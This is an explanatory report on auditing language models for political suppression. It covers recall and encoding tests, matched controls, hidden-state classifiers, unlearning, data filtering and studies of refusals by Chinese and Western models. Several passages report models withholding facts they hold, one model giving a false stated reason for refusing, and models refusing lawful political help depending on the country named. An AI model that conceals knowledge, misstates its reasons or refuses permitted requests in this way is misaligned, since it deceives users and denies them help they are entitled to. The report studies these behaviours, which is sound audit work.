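An unexplained gap is strong evidence of suppression only if the auditor can show that the model has encoded the missing facts. Even then, suppression is only one possible explanation, because models regularly fail to recall encoded facts that nobody has any reason to hide.

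### How often models fail to recall what they have encoded

Calderon and colleagues measured this with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and 13 models from Google and OpenAI. Their standard example is that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test encoding, they gave the model the article's text up to the point where the answer appears, usually about 100 words, and had it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without the text. Two asked for the club and two asked for the band. Each model answered every question eight times.

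A fact counted as encoded if most of the answers were correct on at least one of the two encoding tasks. It counted as recalled only if most of the answers were correct on each of the four plain questions. The standards differ because one success in a favourable context is enough to show that the model has stored a fact, whereas a model that can use the fact should still answer correctly when the question is reworded or reversed.

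Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95 to 98 per cent of the facts, but without extra reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third. The results for Gemini 3 Pro show how much this depends on popularity. Rare facts here come from the least-viewed fifth of the pages and popular facts from the most-viewed fifth. The last two rows follow from the first two:

| Gemini 3 Pro | Rare facts | Popular facts |
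|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled, if encoded | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Encoded but not recalled | 34.7% | 15.3% |
| Not encoded | 5.5% | 0.5% |

When this model failed to recall a rare fact, it had still encoded the fact about 86 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for popular facts. So if an auditor finds that Gemini 3 Pro can't answer a question about a dissident but has encoded the answer, that is what one would expect for almost any subject. The exact percentages depend on the strict standard for recall, which counts a model as failing if it misses one of the four questions, even if it answers the other three.

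Smaller models encode fewer facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85 per cent of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23 per cent at 27 billion. It is therefore more surprising to find that a very small model has encoded an obscure fact, but this still doesn't explain why the model fails to state it.

### Running the same check on controls

The auditor has to find out whether the model recalls fewer of its encoded facts on the suspect subject than on matched controls. Take the 60 questions about a banned protest movement, of which the model answered 18 correctly when the curve predicted 33. Suppose the auditor also tests encoding, and the matched controls behave as the curve predicts. Two possible results for the movement are:

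| Questions | Encoded | Answered correctly | Correct, if encoded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 50 of 60 | 33 | 66% |
| Movement, result A | 50 of 60 | 18 | 36% |
| Movement, result B | 27 of 60 | 18 | 67% |

In result A, the model has encoded as much about the movement as about the controls but answers far fewer of the questions, so something interferes after encoding. In result B, the model states the facts it has encoded at about the usual rate, and the whole shortfall comes from facts it doesn't appear to have encoded. That suggests missing training text, unlearning or an overestimate of exposure, rather than a refusal habit added in post-training.

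The difference between 66 and 36 per cent has a standard error of about 10 percentage points if the questions are independent. Topics also vary in how easily a model recalls them, so the auditor needs several control topics to judge whether a 30-point difference is unusual.

An auditor would also need to change how Calderon and colleagues scored replies. They calculated accuracy from correct and incorrect answers only, leaving out replies that made no attempt. A model that declined seven times and answered correctly once would score 100 per cent, and a fact on which it declined all eight times would drop out of the results. This hardly mattered for general knowledge, where fewer than 5 per cent of replies were unattempted or otherwise ungradable, but in a political audit it could remove the replies that the auditor wants to explain. The recall test should count abstentions as failures. The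 encoding test should exclude them, because a refusal doesn't show whether the fact is stored, but the auditor should report how many there were.

### Evidence from answers and earlier versions

The forced-answer pass already provides some evidence of storage, since a model that produces a correct, hard-to-guess answer must have it from somewhere. Other kinds of evidence need different access to the model and fail in different ways:

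| Evidence | Access needed | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a source-like text | Prompts | The text gives the answer away | The model declines, or learned the fact from very different text |
| Recognising the answer in multiple choice | Prompts | The model guesses or eliminates options | The model declines or picks an official version |
| Answering after extra reasoning | A reasoning mode | The model infers the answer from other facts | Suppression affects the reasoning too |
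| Answers from a base or earlier version | That version | Later training erased the fact | The version is bad at answering questions |
| Classifier on internal activity | The model's parameters | The classifier reacts to a familiar name | The classifier doesn't work on this type of question |

Completion comes closest to the conditions in which the model learned the fact. To reduce false positives, Calderon and colleagues discarded facts that a reader could guess from the preceding text. An auditor can also give the passage to a reference model whose training ended before the event. If that model completes it correctly, the answer can be guessed from the passage. When the audited model fails to complete a passage, the result is weaker evidence than a success, because a model that learned about a protest from news reports may not recognise an encyclopedia's account. The auditor should therefore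 try passages from several sources.

Multiple choice can reveal facts that a model recognises but can't produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9 per cent of encoded facts when the question followed the order of the source text and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. In multiple choice, however, reversed questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models tested.

However, the options can help a model answer correctly without the knowledge being tested. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest option scored 46 per cent on a widely used four-option biology test. An auditor who corrected only for one-in-four guessing would wrongly count (0.46 − 0.25)/0.75 = 28 per cent of the answers as known. The researchers therefore removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version that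 never showed the model the options together, and measured the probability it gave each answer separately.

Extra reasoning helps more with facts the model has encoded. In Calderon and colleagues' study, it recovered 40 to 65 per cent of encoded facts that models built for reasoning couldn't otherwise recall, but only 5 to 20 per cent of facts that they didn't seem to have encoded. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall by 20.1 percentage points on rare facts and 11.3 on popular ones. An answer that appears only after reasoning is therefore good evidence that the model has stored the fact, though the model may have worked it out instead of recalling it.

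Aijaz and colleagues found that reasoning helped much less on obscure facts about Arab culture, raising the share that Gemma 4 12B knew in Arabic from 6.5 to 9.0 per cent. The models failed all eight attempts on 91 to 98 per cent of the facts classed as unknown. Aijaz and colleagues conclude that the models mostly lack these facts, whereas Calderon and colleagues think leading models mostly fail because they can't retrieve facts they have stored. Both could be right, because Aijaz and colleagues tested smaller models on more obscure facts. But eight failures on a plain question can't show that a fact is absent, since the model might have answered correctly if given a passage from the source. Aijaz and colleagues accept that some of the facts may be stored but irretrievable.

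Reasoning might also help distinguish poor recall from suppression. Casademunt and colleagues found that turning on reasoning made no significant difference to Qwen3's honesty on censored topics. If reasoning recovers half of the missing facts on control subjects but almost none on the suspect one, ordinary difficulty in retrieving facts is a poor explanation. This contrast comes from separate studies of different models, so an auditor would need to confirm it within one model.

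Some developers release the *base model*, the version before post-training. If the base model can complete passages about a protest but the finished chatbot can't answer questions about it, post-training may be the cause. The auditor still needs controls, because post-training can also make a model more cautious about everything or weaken its memory of many subjects.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares versions more systematically. The researchers adjusted the base version of Qwen2.5 until its internal activity on harmless text matched that of the post-trained version. The two versions then also matched on every group of prompts except those about politics sensitive in China, where they still differed sharply. In a pair of Llama 2 models, internal activity differed less on these political prompts than on the average harmless prompt. This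 suggests that Qwen's post-training treated these subjects differently, but the researchers don't call the change deliberate, because comparing versions can't rule out a side effect of other training.

A base model is also no help if the developer filtered the text before pretraining, since both versions will then lack the facts.

### Classifiers on hidden states

When a model processes a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*. Researchers can train a simple classifier to predict from these numbers whether the model knows the answer. A common form is

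**P(known) = σ(w · h + c)**

where h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and c is a constant. The researchers fit w and c on questions where they have already tested the model's answers, then apply the classifier to new questions. This needs the model's parameters, so outside auditors can't use it on models such as GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro.

Aijaz and colleagues trained a linear classifier of this kind for each of three models, using 5,000 facts. Each classifier worked from the question alone, before the model had generated a word. They measured performance by *AUC*, the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen known fact a higher score than a randomly chosen unknown one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The AUC was 0.95 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.92 for Gemma 4 12B and 0.89 for Gemma 4 31B. Popularity alone reached no more than 0.60 and question length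 no more than 0.58, so the classifiers were using more than either.

These figures come from an easy version of the task, because the researchers compared only facts the model usually got right with facts it got wrong all eight times. More importantly, they labelled facts by the model's answers, so the classifier predicts whether the model will answer correctly, which isn't the same as whether it has encoded the fact. If suspect questions were among the training examples, the classifier could learn to label suppressed facts as unknown.

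An auditor can avoid that problem by training the classifier on control questions only. If the classifier then gives high scores to declined questions about dissidents, the model's internal activity on those questions resembles the activity that normally precedes a correct answer. The auditor should also check how often the classifier gives high scores to held-out control questions that the model declines or gets wrong.

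### Why a classifier can mistake familiarity for knowledge

Internal activity reflects whether a model is drawing on something it has learned, more than whether its answer is true. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B and a Mistral model with 12,293 prompts in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* They temporarily blocked the flow of information from the subject's name and divided wrong answers into two groups by how much the output changed. If it changed a lot, the model had relied on what it associated with the name. For instance, it may say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago because the two names often appear together. If the output changed little, the model had more or less invented an answer, such as a birthplace for someone it had learned nothing about.

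In Llama, detection methods separated invented answers from correct ones with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93, but the AUC was only 0.48 to 0.69 for wrong answers based on an association. A model that wrongly gives Liu Xiaobo's birthplace as Beijing, where he worked, might therefore look much the same internally as one that correctly recalls Changchun.

Errors caused by an association are concentrated among famous subjects. In the least popular third of the range, 1 per cent of Llama's answers were wrong because of an association and 94 per cent were wrong without one. In the most popular third, the figures were 14 and 34 per cent, so almost three in ten wrong answers were of the kind that classifiers handle badly. This is awkward for an auditor, because the recall curve also gives its clearest predictions for famous subjects.

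A simpler method, predicting from features of the prompt, may also work as well as the classifier. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states improved predictions of whether an answer would be correct by at most 3 percentage points over prompt features, and did slightly worse on obscure questions. They improved predictions of whether the model would refuse or make something up by 7.4 points. The researchers' explanation is that the model's internal activity determines whether it refuses and so must contain that information, while correctness depends on the outside world and the model doesn't have to represent it.

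*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that when models wrote their own answers, ten simple features of the visible answer matched or beat hidden-state classifiers. The researchers then designed a task about moves on a grid, where the wording of a candidate answer didn't indicate whether it was correct. On short routes, the classifier scored 0.70 and the model's own output scored 0.59, with chance at 0.5. Hidden states can therefore contain more than a model's output shows, but a classifier's high score doesn't prove this unless simpler features fail to predict which answers are correct.

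Classifiers also often work only on the kind of task they were trained on. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) traces this to the directions that separate right from wrong answers, which were almost unrelated from one task to another. A classifier trained on capitals and opening dates might therefore give meaningless scores on questions about why the police arrested someone.

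Supplying the answers reduces some of these problems. *LUMOS* (2026) describes a classifier trained on questions paired with one correct and one incorrect answer. An auditor could pair the question about the 2010 Nobel Peace Prize with "Liu Xiaobo" and then with "Barack Obama", and compare the scores. The model doesn't have to answer, so a refusal can't hide the result. The method can still react to a familiar association, so the incorrect answers should also be plausible to the model.

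The choice of layer matters when a model has been trained to give false answers. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier research in which classifiers on the middle layers usually identified the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes matched the false output. An auditor who checked only the last few layers could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't store the fact.

A classifier trained to detect refusals can't establish whether a model is suppressing an answer or doesn't know it either. Son and colleagues trained classifiers to tell questions that models refuse on safety grounds from harmless versions of the same questions. Without further training, these classifiers also identified questions that the models declined for lack of knowledge, with 80 to 86 per cent accuracy. Classifiers trained on the lack-of-knowledge questions and tested on the safety questions were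 only 58 to 63 per cent accurate. If a classifier trained on safety refusals flags a question about a dissident, the model may therefore just not know the answer.

### What censored models turn out to hold

Two studies of models from China show directly that a model can contain facts that it normally leaves out of its answers. Casademunt and colleagues started with 960 questions and kept the 90 on which Qwen3 32B was least accurate. These cover 12 topics, including the Tiananmen Square protests, Falun Gong and the treatment of Uyghurs. To establish what a full answer would contain, they collected 20 answers to each question from GPT-4.1 mini, which discusses these topics freely, and had another model check the facts in them. This gave them more than 1,500 facts.

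The researchers then tried various ways of making two Qwen3 models more forthcoming. Across ten ordinary answers to each question, the smaller model correctly stated 26 per cent of the facts. After further training on general examples of honesty, it stated 73 per cent. None of the examples concerned the censored topics, so the facts must have come from what the model had already learned. The researchers also asked the models whether their own answers were accurate. The better of the two ways of asking worked nearly as well as using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge.

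The study shows that the models had encoded much of what they left out. It doesn't measure how common censorship is, because the researchers chose questions that the larger model answered badly. It also doesn't show how much the same training would have improved answers about equally obscure but uncensored subjects. Some improvement would be likely there too, because ordinary models fail to recall many facts they have encoded. It is unclear whether the model hadn't learned the 27 per cent of facts that never appeared or was still withholding them.

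An auditor can test whether the change improves recall in general by also applying it to control questions. If correct answers rise from 26 to 73 per cent on the suspect topics but only from 60 to 68 per cent on controls with the same exposure, a general improvement in recall explains little of the rise on the suspect topics.

In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) could compare DeepSeek's R1-70B with Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, which DeepSeek had trained further to make R1-70B. They used an automated search to find topics that each model refused, and counted a topic as refused if the model declined at least half of six requests about it. DeepSeek's model refused topics such as human rights, protests and Taiwan, which the Llama model discussed.

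The Llama model's answers show that the knowledge existed before DeepSeek's training, but not that it survived it. Evidence from Rager and colleagues suggests that it did. They report that R1 normally claimed ignorance of the Tiananmen Square protests, but gave a detailed account when they changed the conditions under which it reasoned.

R1-70B also left the reasoning section empty in 96 per cent of its refusals, but only 60 per cent of the replies with an empty section were refusals. The rest included short harmless answers and longer replies that followed the Chinese government's position. An empty section is therefore a reason to look at a reply more closely, but it isn't enough to identify suppression.

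The researchers caution that their method can't tell an intended refusal from one that the model learned by accident, for instance by generalising too far from its safety training. For example, Perplexity retrained R1-70B to remove its political censorship. The researchers found that the new model refused none of the ten groups of sensitive topics they examined when it ran at full numerical precision. A compressed version, which stores each parameter with fewer digits to save computing power, refused all ten. Perplexity had been using the compressed version in its public service, and fixed the problem in April 2025. The model had the facts but withheld them from users, contrary to Perplexity's intent. An audit should therefore test the version that the public uses, and should not assume that the latest developer intended every refusal.

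### When the developer removed the text before training

Filtering the training data is the hardest kind of suppression to identify, because it leaves no stored fact to find. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters after removing documents related to biological threats. Their stricter filter deleted every document containing two or more words from a list, about 8 per cent of the pretraining text. On questions without visible options, the filtered models scored around chance. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

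An auditor who tested these models for hidden biology would find about as little as they would in a model whose developer had never come across the documents. Completion, reasoning and classifiers can't reveal what the model didn't learn. Only a gap measured against unfiltered text would suggest that something was missing, and the auditor would need records of the filtering to show why it was missing.

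Giving a model a passage that contains the answer helps separate missing knowledge from some kinds of trained avoidance. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied a scientific abstract containing the answer to a question, the filtered models did well, because they could use the abstract in place of the missing knowledge. Models that had gone through *circuit breaking*, a form of post-training that disrupts internal activity on a chosen subject, still failed. If a model answers from supplied passages about ordinary protests but not from equally clear passages about a banned one, missing knowledge can't explain the difference. Success with the passage is less informative, since a model that avoids volunteering facts may still repeat them from a text.

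Developers can also combine filtering with active suppression during pretraining. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made a model worse at predicting medical text. To catch up with a model trained on unfiltered text, a model with 1 billion parameters trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone.

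This suggests a possible test for open models. If a model learns new facts about a suspect subject much more slowly than equally unfamiliar facts about control subjects, its developer may have done more than leave text about it out of the training data. The study measured resistance to retraining and wasn't designed to detect suppression, so an auditor would first have to measure how much learning speed varies between ordinary subjects.

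### Whether unlearning removes the fact

Evidence is mixed on whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model, and the result seems to depend on the method. Where the knowledge remains, storage checks can find it. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) compares a model's hidden states before and after unlearning, layer by layer. The states stayed very similar through the first two-thirds of the network and diverged sharply only in the later layers. The researchers conclude that unlearning mostly changed how the model turned its knowledge into output and left the underlying encoding largely intact. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), changing the prompt brought back some supposedly unlearned facts without any change to the model's parameters.

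Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, present evidence that unlearning can change more than a model's output. They measured how closely each fact about Harry Potter or US senators was connected to the rest of what a model knew. Before unlearning, models recalled well-connected facts more often, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. One unlearning method weakened this correlation. Another, which pushes the model away from the targeted text while limiting other changes, reversed it, with correlations of −0.14 to −0.25 across both subjects and all four models.

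On an ordinary subject, a model should do best on the facts with the most connections to others. If it does worst on those, ordinary obscurity is an unlikely cause, and the reversal may be a trace of unlearning even when the facts themselves don't reappear. But the effect is weak, and an auditor would need about 150 independent facts to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of −0.2. A normal pattern also doesn't rule out unlearning, because one unlearning method reverses the pattern while another only weakens it.

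When tests find no stored facts about a subject, the facts may be absent or the tests may have missed them. The auditor can judge which is more likely by running the same tests on control subjects that the model demonstrably knows. If the tests find 95 per cent of the control facts and almost none about the suspect subject, the missing facts are probably absent from the model. If they find only 40 per cent of the control facts, a failure on the suspect subject is much weaker evidence of absence.

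### Verdicts

The auditor needs both the gap and the storage check because they measure different things. In the table, a fact counts as stored only if the evidence is stronger than guessing or familiarity with the name would produce.

| | The model holds the fact | The auditor finds no sign of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **The gap is unexplained** | Strong evidence that something other than ordinary ignorance prevents an answer, provided that the model states what it holds about matched controls much more often. Suppression is the leading explanation if general caution and privacy rules don't account for the difference. Intent remains unproven. | Suppression is possible but unconfirmed. The developer may have filtered the text or unlearned the fact, censors may have removed the text earlier, or the estimate of exposure may be too high. The next step is to compare counts from before and after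 filtering, or from a source the censor doesn't control. |
| **There is no unexplained gap** | Ordinary failure of recall. Models often hold rare facts that they can't state, so this isn't evidence of suppression. | Ordinary ignorance is the simplest explanation. On a very obscure subject, the audit couldn't have detected suppression anyway. |

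## What audits of political topics have found

Researchers have looked for suppression mainly in politics, especially in topics that the Chinese government censors. China's rules require developers to restrict political content, so suppression in Chinese models is likely even before testing. It is harder to work out how much of a model's failure to answer comes from suppression and how much from a lack of training text. The best-known audits did not match their questions by how often the topics appear in training text, and they differ widely in how well they separate the two causes.

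### Nine models and 145 questions

Pan and Xu wrote 145 prompts in Chinese, such as "Please tell me about the reporter Gao Yu", and translated them into English. They took the subjects from three sources: events that censors had removed from Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch's reports on China from 2015 to 2022, and pages of Chinese Wikipedia that the government had blocked individually. They held 100 conversations with each of nine models and asked every question once per conversation, in random order. With Chinese prompts, the refusal rates were:

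| Model | Country | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | China | 60.23% |
| DeepSeek | China | about 36% |
| Ernie Bot | China | 32% |
| ChatGLM | China | 10% |
| Five models from OpenAI and Meta | United States | 0–2.8% |

Pan and Xu identified refusals by searching replies of up to 100 characters for typical refusal phrases. They counted any such reply that expressed an inability to answer, so their totals may include replies in which the model said it did not know. The length limit probably excluded longer evasions.

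DeepSeek also gave completely inaccurate answers about 22 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for BaiChuan and 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. If no reply was counted as both a refusal and completely inaccurate, BaiChuan failed to give the main facts about 68 per cent of the time and DeepSeek about 58 per cent. The two models are much closer on this measure than on refusals alone.

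### What the three checks rule out

Pan and Xu first considered whether gaps in Chinese-language training text could explain the refusals. If so, a model should refuse far less often when asked the same questions in English. The models did refuse less in English, but the difference was much smaller than that between Chinese and American models. Gaps in Chinese-language text therefore can't be the whole explanation. This comparison doesn't rule out gaps in a developer's English text, and it excludes Ernie Bot, which they tested only in Chinese.

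The second check used 30 less-sensitive questions, on subjects that the Chinese government lets people discuss or publicises itself. The Chinese and American models differed much less on these. A Chinese model that was cautious about everything, or generally poor at answering questions about China, should have done badly on them too.

This check would be stronger if the two sets of subjects had similar exposure. Pan and Xu's list of less-sensitive subjects includes Mao Zedong, Xi Jinping, Taiwan and the novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The other 115 include the Tiananmen Square protests and the Dalai Lama, but also a 2013 protest in the village of Pantu and the founder of a small human rights website. Pan and Xu also checked their choice of less-sensitive subjects by confirming that Baidu, a censored Chinese search engine, had information on them. The Chinese web therefore covers those subjects,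 and a model that abstains on obscure subjects would abstain on them less often even without suppression.

They also found that BaiChuan refused most often on democratic movements, a group that includes the Tiananmen protests, and less often on the group that includes little-known local protests. If a lack of training text were the main cause of the refusals, the order would probably be reversed.

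The third check compared models released before and after China's rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before that date, had by far the lowest refusal rate among them. This fits the idea that the rules increased refusals, but the evidence is only one model, and Pan and Xu note that its academic origins could also explain the difference.

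They caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish that regulation caused the refusals. The small number of developers also limits the comparison. All four Chinese models refused more often than any of the five American ones. A randomisation test on models gives a p-value of 1/126, but this rises to 1/15 if the auditor first averages each developer's models.

### What an expected recall curve would add

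An auditor could extend the study by matching each of the 115 more sensitive subjects with controls that have the same exposure, measured by page views and passage counts. For the Pantu protest, suitable controls would be village disputes in other countries and little-known Chinese events that nobody censors, such as factory fires. For Gao Yu, the controls would be other reporters, including some whom other governments have arrested.

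The control prompts should also reveal as much of the answer as the original prompts do. A correct answer about Gao Yu had to state that she is a journalist who was arrested, but the prompt already calls her a reporter. The auditor could measure abstention with the original wording, then measure recall with new questions that have short answers the prompt doesn't reveal. This would work only for model versions that are still available.

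Suppose that the auditor does this for a model that abstains on 68 per cent of the sensitive questions, and gets these results:

| Exposure of the subject | Sensitive questions | Expected abstention | Observed abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 45 | 5% | 75% |
| Medium | 40 | 20% | 70% |
| Low | 30 | 50% | 55% |
| All | 115 | 22% | 68% |

Ordinary caution would then account for 22 of the 68 percentage points. Nearly all of the unexplained gap would come from subjects with high or medium exposure, while the results for obscure subjects would be close to normal. But if the model had abstained on 45, 75 and 95 per cent of the controls in the three bands, ordinary caution would predict the same total of 68 per cent, leaving no overall gap. The refusal rates that Pan and Xu report are consistent with both cases. The American models' low rates are also inconclusive, because models differ so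 much in how readily they abstain.

The same controls would help explain why one Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. The prompt had called him a Nobel Peace Prize winner. A model that had learned nothing about him could have made up a biography from that description, since many Nobel laureates are scientists and peace is associated with nuclear weapons. A model trained to avoid discussing him could also have made up a biography to replace the facts.

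The auditor could use the same wording to ask about 20 other peace laureates with similar page views. Ordinary ignorance could explain the answer about Liu if the model also invented lives for many of them, but would be a poor explanation if it described nearly all of them correctly. If the model identified Liu correctly in even a few of the 100 conversations, it had encoded who he was. That result would be consistent with the evidence that Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 hold facts they normally leave out.

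### Politicians in six languages

Noels and colleagues partly controlled for exposure by including only people with a Wikipedia article in all six official UN languages. They also left out the smallest models, which often fail to recognise people. They analysed 156,486 answers and classed 3.3 per cent as refusals and 8.8 per cent as hallucinations, meaning that the answer didn't match the person.

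Models tended to refuse most often when asked about people from their developer's country. DeepSeek and Qwen refused more questions about people born in China than about people born elsewhere. The Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT refused most often when asked about people born in Russia, and they also refused very often when prompted in Russian. Google's Gemini, with its default safety filters on, refused most often when asked about people from the United States and other developed countries.

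A shortage of text probably doesn't explain why a Russian model fails on Russian politicians, or why Gemini fails on American ones. A developer may deliberately make a model cautious about politicians in its own country, for instance to avoid false statements during an election. This would also be suppression if the developer intended to withhold information, wherever the developer is based. The refusal rates alone don't show why the developer did it.

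Some of the refusals had more ordinary causes. Gemini's answer about Michael Collins counted as a refusal because it noted that the name could mean an Irish revolutionary or an American astronaut. One of Mistral's refusals followed a prompt with a misspelled name. In other cases, models replied only that they did not know the politician, which could reflect ignorance or extra caution about that person.

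An auditor could test whether a model lacks information about sensitive politicians by asking it about less sensitive ones with similar page views. Suppose the model invents a biography for 30 per cent of the less sensitive politicians and replies that it has no information about 5 per cent. If it gives that reply for about 35 per cent of the sensitive politicians and invents almost nothing, it is treating the two groups differently. If the proportions are similar in both groups, the replies probably reflect ordinary ignorance.

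Noels and colleagues also looked for omissions, which they called "soft censorship". They counted one when a model left out a kind of crime or achievement that at least 80 per cent of the models describing that person mentioned. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan rarely refused to discuss Chinese figures but often made such omissions. This measure needs particular care for China, because only 9 of the 57 Chinese-born figures had a crime that enough models mentioned to meet the threshold. Most of the models were Western, so the method may also count a difference of viewpoint as an omission.

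### Changing only the country

Auditors can avoid the problem of exposure by using requests that require little knowledge. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested ten models with such requests. They first compared refusals of 58 harmful political requests, on subjects such as election manipulation and press censorship, with refusals of 58 non-political ones of similar severity. Chinese models refused more than American ones, and this gap was 18.4 percentage points larger for the political requests.

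The result was inconclusive. When the researchers reassigned the country labels in every possible way, 24 per cent of the assignments gave a difference at least as large as the observed one. Leaving out GPT-4o and Gemini changed the estimate from 18.4 to −0.9 points, so the result depended heavily on which American models were in the comparison.

Their second experiment compared each model with itself. They wrote 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity, such as organising a petition. Each request had three versions, which differed only in the names of the cities and the government. One version was set in China, one in a foreign democracy and one in a fictional place. With English prompts, the refusal rates were:

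| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four from China | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four from the United States | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

A lack of training text can't explain this pattern. The Chinese models refused most requests set in Beijing and other Chinese cities, though they must have been trained on a great deal of text about those places. They helped with most requests set in an invented city, which they can't have learned anything about. General caution can't explain the pattern either, because it would affect all three versions.

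The American models refused nearly a quarter of the requests set in China but almost none of those set elsewhere. One possible reason is concern for the user's safety, since organising a petition can be riskier in China than in Canada. The experiment shows that the setting affects the models' responses, but it doesn't identify the cause in either group.

Liu and colleagues also varied what the user wanted to do. The Chinese models refused 32.6 per cent of requests that only expressed a political opinion and 59.7 per cent of those that would help people act together. Even when the activity supported the government, their refusal rate rose from 23.6 to 53.7 per cent. This resembles an earlier finding about Chinese social media, where censors often left criticism of the government online but removed posts that could lead to collective action. The American models' refusal rate rose less, by 14.5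 percentage points.

An auditor should therefore divide suspect questions by subject as well as by exposure. A model may answer questions about corruption normally but avoid questions about equally well-documented protests. If the audit combines the two subjects, the normal answers about corruption will hide part of the gap.

The Chinese models withheld help differently depending on the prompt language. When the researchers repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23 per cent of the political answers avoided the request without refusing outright, for example by directing the user to official channels, compared with 2 per cent in English. Counting only refusals made the difference between China and the foreign democracy look much smaller in Chinese than in English. Counting evasive answers as well removed part of that discrepancy. An auditor who records only refusals could wrongly conclude that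 a Chinese model is more open in Chinese.

### Requests to criticise governments

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) found a similar pattern across more countries. The Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about online content, tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It asked them in English for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and governments. The models refused 34 per cent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and 14 per cent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

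Some of the largest differences were in American models. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 refused 59 per cent of requests about the first group and 16 per cent of those about the second. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused 30 and 0 per cent, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast refused none about either group. The refusals came from the models themselves, because the Board had switched off the cloud services' extra filters.

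A model's stated reason for refusing can be false. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes replied that it couldn't write protest flyers about any political leader, and it refused all five requests for a flyer about Xi Jinping. But it wrote all five about Donald Trump and all five about King Charles III.

The results provide little evidence about factual recall. A model might refuse to write a flyer attacking Xi but accurately answer a question about his policies. The Board doesn't identify the cause, but suggests it could be training data, the combined effects of safety training, or deliberate restrictions. Local law doesn't fully explain the results. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 per cent of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for free speech, compared with an average of 7.5 per cent for the other four countries in Taiwan's group.

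### Filters around the model

Some political refusals come from the service that runs the model, and a test that puts the answer in the prompt can reveal them. Spörer (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, gave models extracts from company reports and asked about revenue, cash flow and similar matters. Eight models from Chinese developers refused 18 times in 23,736 attempts (0.08 per cent), and no other model refused.

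The refusals were rare but followed a pattern. Three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the drinks company Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. They returned the "Content Exists Risk" error that Qiu and colleagues had found on political topics. Zhipu's GLM 5 refused questions about Ralph Lauren, whose report mentions disruption from protests in Hong Kong. The questions were about money and the models had text to answer from, so they did not need to know about the political subject.

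The result also depended on the *endpoint*, the address through which a program reaches the model. Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2.6 model refused 20 questions, including six about Nintendo with no apparent political content. When Spörer sent the same questions through another company's service, Kimi answered all 20. Three other Chinese models refused no questions, but Spörer reached them through outside services, so their developers' own endpoints might have filtered the questions. An audit should therefore record the endpoint as well as the model version, and send suspect and control questions through the same endpoint.

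Filters can also block questions that have nothing to do with politics. Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect that a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong triggered the refusal. An auditor who had asked only about Chinese landmarks might have mistaken the refusal for a gap in the model's knowledge.

### Monitoring changes over time

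Most audits test a model only once, but developers can change what their models refuse without announcing it. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test about every two weeks. It gives models the text of 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues and asks them to repeat it. Repeating text requires no knowledge of the subject, so ordinary ignorance can't explain a refusal.

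In September 2025, refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 per cent across the monitored systems. DeepSeek refused many pages on topics sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models did not. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 began refusing much more content about Israel in August 2025, and its GPT-5 began refusing content about medication abortion in early September, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill on mailing the drugs. The timing alone doesn't show that the bill or any other event caused the change.

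Many refusals had a less political explanation. In the first run, 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 refusals gave the length of the text as the reason. When Dai and colleagues later retried such texts in shortened form, the models repeated some of them. Other refusals cited copyright, although Wikipedia's licences allow copying.

Small samples also make changes in a single topic's refusal rate hard to interpret. The researchers collected ten pages per topic, so one extra refusal raises a topic's rate by about ten percentage points. With hundreds of topics and a new run every two weeks, some jumps will occur by chance. An auditor who sees a jump should repeat the test on new pages about the same topic and check whether refusals of control pages rose at the same time.

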